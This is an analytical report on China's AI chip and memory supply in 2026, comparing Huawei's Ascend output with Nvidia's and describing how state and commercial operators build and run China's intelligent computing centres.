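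The 950 is probably SMIC's first real test in making large AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. By Epoch AI's production estimates, all the 910Cs made through 2026 and the last 300,000 of the older 910Bs need about 2.4 million dies, before any losses in packaging. SMIC may therefore have made few of those dies.

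Fifteen Chinese companies are competing for SMIC's limited capacity to make AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the companies' ability to design chips. SMIC, the only Chinese manufacturer of chips this advanced, ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter while raising its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That percentage is for the whole company, which also makes many simpler chips.

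Epoch AI thinks memory is the tighter limit, and Liu Xihe's figure of 70,000 wafers a month for SMIC's advanced line supports this. At 31 chips per wafer, the line could make all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects this year in two weeks. Even at a fifth of that yield, it would need less than three months. But Liu Xihe also estimates that China makes 2.6 million AI chips a year, which is only three per wafer. If the whole line made chips the size of the 950, fewer than 4 per cent of the dies would be working, which is hard to believe. Most of the wafers must go to other products, or the line must be smaller than Liu Xihe states.

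### Memory from stockpiles, smugglers and CXMT

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. It estimates that Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes in late 2024 and 2025, including what it lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

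Huawei saved some HBM by leaving it out of the 950PR. That chip probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already produces LPDDR in quantity. A purported photograph of the 950PR fits this explanation, since the memory appears to sit too far from the processor to be HBM. Half of the chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 use this substitute.

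HBM is much harder to make than LPDDR because CXMT has to thin its memory dies, stack them and connect the layers through thousands of tiny vertical holes. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. It reportedly delayed production of the older HBM3 to the second half of 2026 (Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*).

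Only slightly more than 20 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable in October, according to a Reuters report relayed in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent. About 30 per cent of production survives the making of the dies and 70 per cent of that survives stacking, which leaves 21 per cent, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). According to the same article, the memory's performance is closer to that of HBM3, and mass production is expected to begin only at the end of the year. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, has mass-produced HBM3E since 2024, and it and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4, The Investor reports.

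It is therefore unclear where the memory in today's 950DTs comes from. According to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), no Chinese company had HBM in volume production by late November, and Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without naming a supplier. Huawei designs some HBM itself, but a factory still has to make it. The company is due to present a paper on its design at a chip conference in February 2027 (すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026)).

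Some of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is smuggled. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into one method. US rules ban the export of HBM by itself, but whether they restrict a finished chip depends on its processor. Smugglers have Samsung and SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak for data centres, ship the chips to Hong Kong and carry them into the mainland. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

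A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of smuggled HBM3E memory now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, not far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the whole chip. The increase could explain part of the price China Mobile paid in October. Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they obey the export rules. The Information's sources, most of them anonymous, establish that smuggling happens but don't say how much memory gets through.

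### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory can support and adds up the results. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's chip counts into H100-equivalents, using each chip's rated speed.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, including stock that smuggling in 2025 saved | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
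| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The stockpile and smuggling supply about a third of the chips and more than 40 per cent of the computing power, but these sources may not last.

By the same method, Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei will therefore ship a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips matches what the company expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

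The individual rows are much less certain. The smuggling estimate is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory, converted into an amount of memory at $15 per gigabyte. That matches last year's street price, but the Shenzhen broker's price is well over $100 per gigabyte. If smugglers charged anything like that for most of 2026, the same revenue would correspond to far less memory.

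The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT may be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so this year's chips come from wafers started by about July, when production was still low. Without these assumptions about timing, Huawei could make 960,000 of these 950DTs instead of 240,000, and its total computing power would rise to about 5.4 per cent of Nvidia's. The autumn's news from CXMT suggests that even 240,000 may be too many. If Huawei made none of these chips, its total would be 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei is far behind Nvidia in every case, but the number of chips suitable for training could be several times higher or lower.

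### What Chinese memory alone could support

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend more on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI therefore also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using HBM from CXMT and XMC alone, leaving out the 950PR. It breaks the gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
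|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Nearly all of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 comes from memory. Nvidia gets far more HBM wafers than Huawei and loses a smaller share of them to defects. By 2028 CXMT may be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month with better yields, so the memory gap should shrink to less than a sixth of its 2026 size. But Nvidia will have moved to a much faster chip, Rubin Ultra, by then, and the gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory will more than triple. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would reach about a million H100-equivalents, still roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

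The figures for 2028 are especially uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte per chip, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

Huawei cannot easily put less memory on each chip, because it would then need more processors from SMIC to use the memory it has. It is currently putting more on each chip instead. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the Ascend 960 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. That is three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, but the 960 is only twice as fast in FP8. Huawei would therefore get a third less FP8 computing power from the same supply of memory if it made 960s rather than those 950DTs. Some customers will still prefer the 960, because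 larger models fit on fewer chips.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory bandwidth often matters more for inference. Measured by bandwidth, chips made with Chinese HBM reach 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Adding the 950PRs, the 910Cs and the chips with smuggled memory, at their rated bandwidths, raises the 2026 figure to between 5 and 6 per cent. Bandwidth is the fairer measure for a company that mainly runs finished models, but Huawei does only moderately better on it.

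### Why the published percentages differ

If Epoch AI is right, Tim Fist's figure of 2 per cent, which Tobin quoted in February, is too low as a count of chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the computing capacity of 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at under 1 per cent of what its American competitors produce.

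Most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates use the same units. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia buys 52 per cent of the world's HBM this year. If other foreign chipmakers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, foreign chipmakers, including Nvidia, make about 44 million H100-equivalents in total. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 2 per cent of that, and the computing power of 750,000 Ascend 950s is 0.9 per cent.

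| Estimate for 2026 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Huawei chips (Epoch AI) | Nvidia | 25% |
| Huawei's computing power (Epoch AI) | Nvidia | under 4% |
| Huawei's computing power, median case (Council on Foreign Relations) | Nvidia | under 3% |
| Number of Chinese AI chips (Fist, in Tobin) | All foreign companies | 2% |
| Computing power of 750,000 new Huawei chips (Perry World House) | American competitors | under 1% |

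Fist's figure therefore makes sense as a share of computing power, and the newspaper may have described it loosely. The figure might also count only chips that China can make without foreign parts.

Fist also said that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory capacity as Chinese ones. He almost certainly meant HBM. CXMT has about 7 per cent of the global market for ordinary memory, so the ratio there would be no more than about 14. His figure is close to Epoch AI's 73, but the two estimates differ more than they appear to, because Epoch AI compares only Nvidia with only Huawei. Its assumptions imply a ratio of a little over 100 between all foreign producers and all Chinese ones. Both estimates still imply that memory is extremely scarce.

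### Other Chinese chipmakers

Other Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips. Liu Xihe reports that Huawei gets about 43 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity, the chip designer Cambricon 11 per cent, and a dozen or so other companies the rest. If each company's output were proportional to its share of capacity, Huawei would make 1.1 million chips this year, Cambricon 290,000 and the others 1.2 million. The Huawei figure is close to the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate.

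Alibaba has put more than 100,000 of its own chips into its public cloud. Baidu has designed AI chips for years and plans to list that business separately on the stock market. Tencent has invested in the chipmaker Enflame. These companies mostly design inference chips, which are easier to make and have a large market.

China's other chip companies add computing power equal to somewhere between a quarter of Huawei's and nearly all of it. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's total, which implies 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, just under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Liu Xihe's numbers would give about 7 per cent if the other companies' chips were as fast as an Ascend 950, but that is what SMIC could make, and the companies may not get enough memory to finish them all.

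Chinese chipmakers compete for the same parts, so more chipmakers will not necessarily mean many more chips. Alibaba's chip subsidiary and Cambricon are testing CXMT's new memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as rival chipmakers grow.

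### Whether output could outrun the forecasts

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and other estimates for Huawei went up to 400,000. In December the Council on Foreign Relations assumed 800,000 as a deliberately generous case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many.

The forecasters were wrong mainly because they underestimated how many foreign parts Huawei had. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs at two dies each, but that a shortage of HBM would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The stockpile and smuggling probably supplied the missing memory. Huawei could surprise forecasters again if it has more hidden foreign parts, but the 2025 result is weak evidence of how fast Chinese factories can grow.

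Huawei is trying to build its own supply. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises taking that target seriously. Huawei may also be building memory factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen, as part of a network of at least 11 chip factories, according to ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). Huawei denies this.

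In September Huawei brought its next training chip forward by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But an earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory, and Huawei admitted at the September event that it could not meet demand.

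SMIC's results are weak evidence of how many AI processors it can make. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but the AI-related products that beat its expectations were controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, a type often used to manage power (Ma, 2026, in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). None of these is an AI processor. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects supplies for AI to stay tight through 2027 and memory supply to catch up with demand in mid to late 2028, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*.

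Epoch AI also estimated Huawei's output under very favourable assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That memory would cost $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and about $300 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price, even if every unit held 36 gigabytes. In another scenario, China expands its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its output this year but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Growth on that scale would fill many large clusters in China.

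### Chips stacked in layers

Huawei's long-term plan for working around SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit on each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power.

Huawei is trying this on phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 per cent less power and runs at a 13 per cent higher peak speed. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running more slowly, so customers do not get that saving at the higher peak speed. Only the most critical parts of the chip have a second layer. Huawei has begun testing the 2027 version, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its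 Kirin Chips* (2026).

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because their dies are larger and hotter. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies to pair, so both dies in a pair have to work. At the defect rate used above, 49 per cent of stacked Kirin dies would work, compared with 12 per cent of dies the size of the Ascend 950's and less than 2 per cent of the largest dies. Bonding failures would lower these shares. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip gives off hundreds, and heat from the inner layer is difficult to remove. Stacking also uses twice as many of SMIC's wafers for each chip.

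China does have some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in a similar way, and American rules don't restrict most of the bonding machines. Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on logic. Memory normally connects along the edge of a die, but doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area while only doubling its edge. Stacking would allow connections across the whole face, so their number would grow as fast as the die's computing power.

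The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, which Epoch AI thinks may require more than two layers. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometre process from TSMC. Stacking could eventually make each of Huawei's chips much faster, but it comes too late to help fill the clusters Chinese companies want to build in the next two years.

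## Who builds and runs the intelligent computing centres

Many of China's scarce AI chips go to intelligent computing centres. The state runs roughly half the market, though Tobin described the centres in general as essentially state-run data centres. Cloud companies such as Alibaba and commercial data-centre companies run most of the rest, and some state-owned operators rent chips from other firms.

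The official term "intelligent computing centre" covers facilities with any kind of owner. A glossary from Beijing's city government defines one as infrastructure that provides AI computing with clusters of servers built around GPUs, FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure for particular tasks) and similar processors. The definition sets no minimum size, so a hall with a few hundred chips and a site with 100,000 both count.

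### Four kinds of operator

Guo sorts the operators into four types, using a classification from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. He gives market shares for every type except local state companies.

| Type of operator | Market share | Examples | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms operators | 28% | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Central government |
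| Public cloud companies | 25% | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud | Mostly private shareholders |
| Computing-service providers | 22% | GDS | Mostly private shareholders |
| Local state companies | 25%, if the four shares add up to 100% | City and county investment companies | Local governments |

On these figures, state-controlled companies have 53 per cent of the market. The estimate is rough, because Guo does not say whether the shares refer to revenue or capacity. The shares may also leave out chips that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own models.

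The telecoms operators behave much like businesses. The central government controls them, but they sell shares to the public and compete for customers. They already owned data centres and the fibre connecting them when demand for AI began to grow quickly. China Mobile's revenue from intelligent computing services rose by 130 per cent in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose by 95 per cent. Guo writes that the three operators as a group make a profit.

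Local state companies have different reasons to build. Liu Xihe explains that local officials have to show their superiors that they are carrying out national policy, and a computing centre gives them numbers to report, such as money invested, racks installed and PFLOPS. An AI company cares about the price of a card-hour and the cost of a million tokens, which do not appear in those reports. In 2024 local authorities and companies issued 458 tenders related to intelligent computing centres. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. The builders are often city investment companies already heavily in debt.

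CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that centres led by local governments and state platforms have the greatest need to become more useful. It recommends matching a centre's size to its purpose. Pre-training a large general model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips with a speed measured in EFLOPS, while a few hundred PFLOPS is enough to run finished models or train small ones. A small county centre can therefore be useful if there is nearby demand for small jobs.

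Building a centre, owning its chips and running it can also be three separate businesses. China Unicom's subsidiary in Qinghai, for example, sought a supplier to provide 256 servers for five years. In Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, Envision, a private company best known for wind turbines, provides the building, power and cooling, and customers bring and manage their own chips.

Envision's site opened in the summer of 2026 with one building of 120,000 square metres. *百万卡时代来了！* (2026), an article on the technology site Jiqizhixin, reports that Envision plans 2 gigawatts of capacity across the whole site, enough for a million chips with a combined speed of a million PFLOPS. More than 80 per cent of the electricity is to come over a direct line from Envision's wind farm. Batteries would smooth out the supply, since wind varies from hour to hour and training needs steady power. The plan allows 2 kilowatts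 per chip, more than the 1.46 kilowatts used by each chip in a CloudMatrix, including its share of the rest of the system, so the planned power and chip count are consistent. But the article is promotional, and it does not give the number of chips installed.

### From city projects to a national network

The programme began before large language models became popular. In 2020 the central government made data centres part of "new infrastructure", a national investment drive. That December the State Information Center, a government research body, published *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (2020), a planning guide for the centres. It lists eleven uses, including speech recognition, driverless cars, medical imaging, shops without staff, and farming. Large language models are not among them, so cities that followed the guide planned for a different kind of AI from the one that now needs most of the chips.

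In the same month, Xinhua Finance warned in *新基建浪潮下数据中心迎来发展机遇期* (2020) that the rapid growth of data centres in western China could lead to duplicate building and strain local governments' budgets.

China had only a little over 20 intelligent computing centres at the end of 2021, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. A Chinese index of computing power, translated into English by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the number slightly below 20, with more than 20 others under construction.

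In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (*dongshu xisuan*), which set up eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres within them. Four hubs are in or near large markets: Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and electricity are cheaper. The idea was to send work that can tolerate a delay from the crowded east to the west. In 2023 MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* added yearly targets up to 2025 and put more emphasis on AI computing. (MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.)

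The government set up a national computing network to monitor the capacity of many centres and direct work to them, because the hubs alone did not help companies find free chips in other provinces. Guo dates the first phase to June 2022 and counts 578 pools of computing resources connected to it from all 31 provinces. The network now monitors more than 60 per cent of the country's computing power, according to CCTV News's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用* (2026). Researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen are developing fibre with four channels instead of one for a high-capacity line of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou.

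A faster line helps a customer use a distant centre, but it cannot turn several centres into one large cluster. Data takes 3.5 milliseconds to travel from Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to Beijing, which is thousands of times longer than inside a supernode and far too long for chips that share a model's layers. The network also includes incompatible chips, and Guo says that efficiency drops sharply when a job combines chips from different makers.

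The plan for 2026 to 2030 makes the network a bigger priority. Its outline calls for more work on Eastern Data, Western Computing and for a nationwide integrated network, according to People's Daily's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026). The computing network is also one of the "six networks", infrastructure systems that the government has chosen to expand. Policy has also moved towards larger sites. *国外超大规模智算集群体系结构发展的10个趋势* (2026), a paper in a Chinese computing journal, notes that this year's Government Work Report proposed building very large intelligent computing clusters as a national project.

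MIIT added some details in September in its plan for the communications industry. According to a CCTV News summary, the plan calls for the "orderly" construction of clusters with 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, and sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030. Reaching that from the mid-2026 total would take growth of about 40 per cent a year, much slower than the 177 per cent of the past year. The target is still demanding, because the extra 7,600 EFLOPS equals the 16-bit speed of about 7.6 million of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 960s.

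Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center told CCTV that the computing network would bring about 4 trillion yuan ($600 billion) of new direct investment over the five years. Most of it is to be "social investment", meaning money from outside government budgets, which can include spending by state-owned as well as private companies. The total averages 800 billion yuan a year, and China Mobile's planned spending on AI computing in 2027 would cover about an eighth of that. The figure is one official's forecast, not a budget, and it also includes power systems and the equipment for monitoring and directing work.

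Cities add their own incentives. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, according to Lian (2026), including 50 million yuan of "computing vouchers" that help local users pay for capacity. It has also set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund. At the price in the Qinghai tender, the vouchers would pay for fewer than 300 chips running all year. The city has about 120 EFLOPS of AI computing, equivalent to 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, so the vouchers can attract small users but not fill the centres.

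Jiujiang, a smaller city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity to support its Poyang Lake centre. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city's industry fund has 2 billion yuan and has paid out more than half, mostly for power and computing infrastructure. Both cities have put far more money into industry funds than Hohhot spends on vouchers each year.

### What 2,185 EFLOPS counts

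By June 2026 China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures that Liu Xihe cites. The best-known figure for the country's capacity is MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS. Xinhua, reporting on a government press conference, gives the number format as FP16, a 16-bit format that chips usually process as fast as BF16.

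Another official total for the same date is 10 per cent higher. Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development, put AI computing at 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). He said this was 50.9 per cent more than at the end of 2025. That implies an earlier total of 1,590 EFLOPS, which is the figure the National Data Administration reported. The data agencies and MIIT therefore appear to keep separate counts. Liu Xihe gives a third total of 2,450 EFLOPS, but describes it as computing power in general, so it may include ordinary processors.

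All these totals add up the theoretical speed of installed chips, whether or not anyone is using them. MIIT counts 16-bit speed, so Huawei's full Atlas 950, which has 8 EFLOPS in FP8, would add only about 4 EFLOPS to MIIT's total. Official comparisons with laptops are even less reliable. Beijing's glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with 2 million ordinary laptops, but when the city's public AI platform passed 10 EFLOPS in March 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equated that with 5 million high-performance notebooks, a quarter of the number the glossary's rate would give.

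The official growth figure is also hard to reconcile with the supply of chips. A rise of 177 per cent means the total was about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025 and grew by about 1,400 EFLOPS in a year. That increase equals about 1.4 million H100s, more than the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply for all Chinese chipmakers in the whole of 2026, and they made fewer in 2025.

Imported and smuggled chips account for some of the difference. More centres may also have started reporting capacity they already had, since the government has been connecting them to its monitoring system. Some operators may count chips at their highest advertised speed. For several Nvidia chips, that figure is doubled by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zero and can be skipped. Without a breakdown by chip, nobody outside the government can tell how much each factor contributes, so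 the total is a poor basis for estimating how many good chips China has.

International comparisons have the same problems, and American companies also do not report to a national register. Guo gives China 14.5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 and the United States 68.9 per cent. China plausibly ranks second, but the exact ratio depends on who did the counting, which chips they included and which number format they used.

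The official figures are more useful for showing where the chips are. Four years after the launch of Eastern Data, Western Computing, more than half of the country's AI computing power is still in the east. Eastern provinces have 55.9 per cent, western ones 32.6 per cent, central ones 10.6 per cent and the north-east 0.9 per cent, according to Guo. Hu said that the eight hubs have nearly 90 per cent.

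Capacity is also concentrated in large sites. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. Most other centres must be much smaller, and by CAICT's standard they are unsuitable for pre-training a large general model.

### China Mobile's centre in Hohhot

China Mobile owns and runs one of the larger centres, in a new district outside Hohhot. The campus covers about 93 hectares and has around 20,000 AI chips from several makers, according to Economic Information Daily's *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (2026). China Mobile ordered 3,840 Ascend chips for the site in August.

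Its customers are mostly the sort of business and public-sector users that a telecoms operator already serves, rather than famous AI companies. They have used it to build a model for the oil industry that interprets conditions in wells, an assistant for students and researchers at a university, and a model that grades animal feed grasses.

The centre uses China Mobile's Jiutian software to manage all the chips and assign jobs to them. Customers can use chips from different makers through one system, but a large training job may still run badly on a mix of them.

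Tang Xuwen, who manages the centre's computing business, said the cluster achieves more than 90 per cent of the ideal speed-up as it adds chips. A job on ten times as many chips would then run at least nine times as fast, though the result depends on how many chips the test started with. He also said the longest uninterrupted training run lasted 22 days. At the failure rate that Meta recorded on its H100s, a job on 20,000 chips would stop about every two and a half hours. Either the 22-day run used far fewer chips, or the centre does not count failures that its software handles automatically.

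The centre also adjusts its work to the supply of renewable power. When there is plenty of sunshine, it runs more training and data processing. On windy nights it runs non-urgent inference jobs, and when sun and wind are both weak it relies on batteries and the grid. Liquid cooling helps keep its total electricity use to as little as 1.15 times what its computers need, below the limit of 1.2 that MIIT has set for new large centres by 2030.

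China Telecom has a newer cluster in the Greater Bay Area hub, built from more than 10,000 Chinese chips in supernodes and meant for developing large language models. Liu Zhijun, who is in charge of planning and building the site, told CCTV that the cluster would cut the training time for trillion-parameter models from a year to about six months. That is still slow when leading laboratories release new models several times a year.

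### The largest cluster of Chinese chips

The largest cluster of Chinese-made AI chips known to be in regular use is Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, Henan province. Sugon showed it in Shanghai in July under the name Dawning 8000. It had 60,000 chips in April, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), and Sugon announced on 10 July that the cluster had reached 100,000.

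The Sugon 8000 does not use Huawei's chips. A company announcement, *曙光8000正式落成* (2026), names Hygon, a Chinese designer of processors and AI chips, as one of the suppliers. Sugon's Li Bin told China Securities Journal, in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026), that the system uses six models of Chinese chip. These probably include network chips and ordinary processors.

Sugon 8000 also differs from Huawei's clusters in purpose. It handles number formats from 64-bit down to 8-bit. Scientists need 64-bit numbers to simulate weather or aircraft, because small errors build up over many steps. AI models work well with shorter ones. The same machine can therefore run a simulation, train a model on the results and check the model's predictions with another simulation. But circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up chip space that an AI company would rather use for shorter numbers.

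People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用* (2026) describes how Sugon cools the machine. All the computing equipment sits in a liquid that boils at about 50 degrees Celsius. The equipment runs at 80 to 90 degrees, so the liquid boils and carries the heat away as vapour, which then condenses and flows back. The whole system weighs 1,500 tonnes and contains more than 1,600 kilometres of cable.

No official account gives the cluster's speed in a standard unit. An engineer told CCTV that it could do as many calculations in one second as all of humanity could in 200 years. If he meant one calculation per person per second, that is about 50 EFLOPS, or 0.5 PFLOPS per chip. If those calculations were in a 16-bit format, each chip would be about as fast as an Ascend 950, and the cluster would have a little over 2 per cent of the national total.

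People's Daily reports that the cluster was fully loaded in its first week and handled an average of more than 150,000 jobs a day. Running 100,000 chips for a full day takes 2.4 million chip-hours, so the average job used about 16 chip-hours, the equivalent of running one eight-chip server for two hours. Sugon says that more than 70 applications have run on about 10,000 chips, but it has not announced a job that used all 100,000. So far, Sugon 8000 has worked mainly as a shared facility for thousands of researchers, and its record provides little evidence on whether 100,000 Chinese chips can train one model together.

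Government ministries guided the creation of the National Supercomputing Internet, which gives users access to Sugon 8000 and other machines. It is more of a public service than most intelligent computing centres are. The network opened in April 2024 and has more than 1.4 million registered users. New users receive 200 free card-hours and 10 million tokens.

The figure of more than 500,000 in the People's Daily article on Sugon 8000 is the number of jobs the cluster handled on its busiest day. A claim that the newspaper reported a cluster with more than 500,000 chips is therefore wrong. According to the article, the whole supercomputing network, which joins many sites, has more than 250,000 accelerator cards. Even the largest cluster Huawei is deploying has 256,000 chips. CCTV News was still presenting Sugon 8000 as a national milestone in October. A Chinese cluster with 500,000 chips is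 at most a plan. Sugon and a research institute in Beijing have begun work on another machine, also with 100,000 chips.

### How the state steers centres towards Chinese chips

The government has not published its strongest measure. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. If the report is accurate, the rule covers most new centres owned by local governments and can also cover private ones that accept a subsidy. It does not apply to centres that already had Nvidia chips or to companies that build entirely with their own money, which helps explain why Nvidia's chips are still common in China.

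Public purchasing rules are milder. Since January 2026, government bodies comparing Chinese and foreign products have had to treat the Chinese bid as 20 per cent cheaper than it is. A Chinese system priced at 120 million yuan would count as 96 million and beat a foreign one at 100 million. The rule applies to government departments and public institutions such as hospitals and universities, but generally not to commercial purchases by state-owned companies such as China Mobile.

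In its September plan, MIIT also encourages the industry to do more to adapt its systems to Chinese chips. Some provinces reportedly offer cheap electricity to centres with Chinese chips, which gives centres a further reason to use them.

The telecoms operators' orders probably have more influence than any of these rules. When an operator fills a centre with Ascend supernodes, its customers' models have to run on Huawei's CANN software. The orders also give Huawei predictable demand and let smaller customers try the chips without buying any.

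Their orders grew quickly in late 2026. CFi.CN's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用* (2026), a summary of brokerage research, puts two China Mobile tenders at more than 72,000 Ascend chips in total, with bids totalling 11.7 billion yuan. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply a price of about 160,000 yuan per chip, less than a third of what China Mobile paid in October and half what it paid for the older 910C in August.

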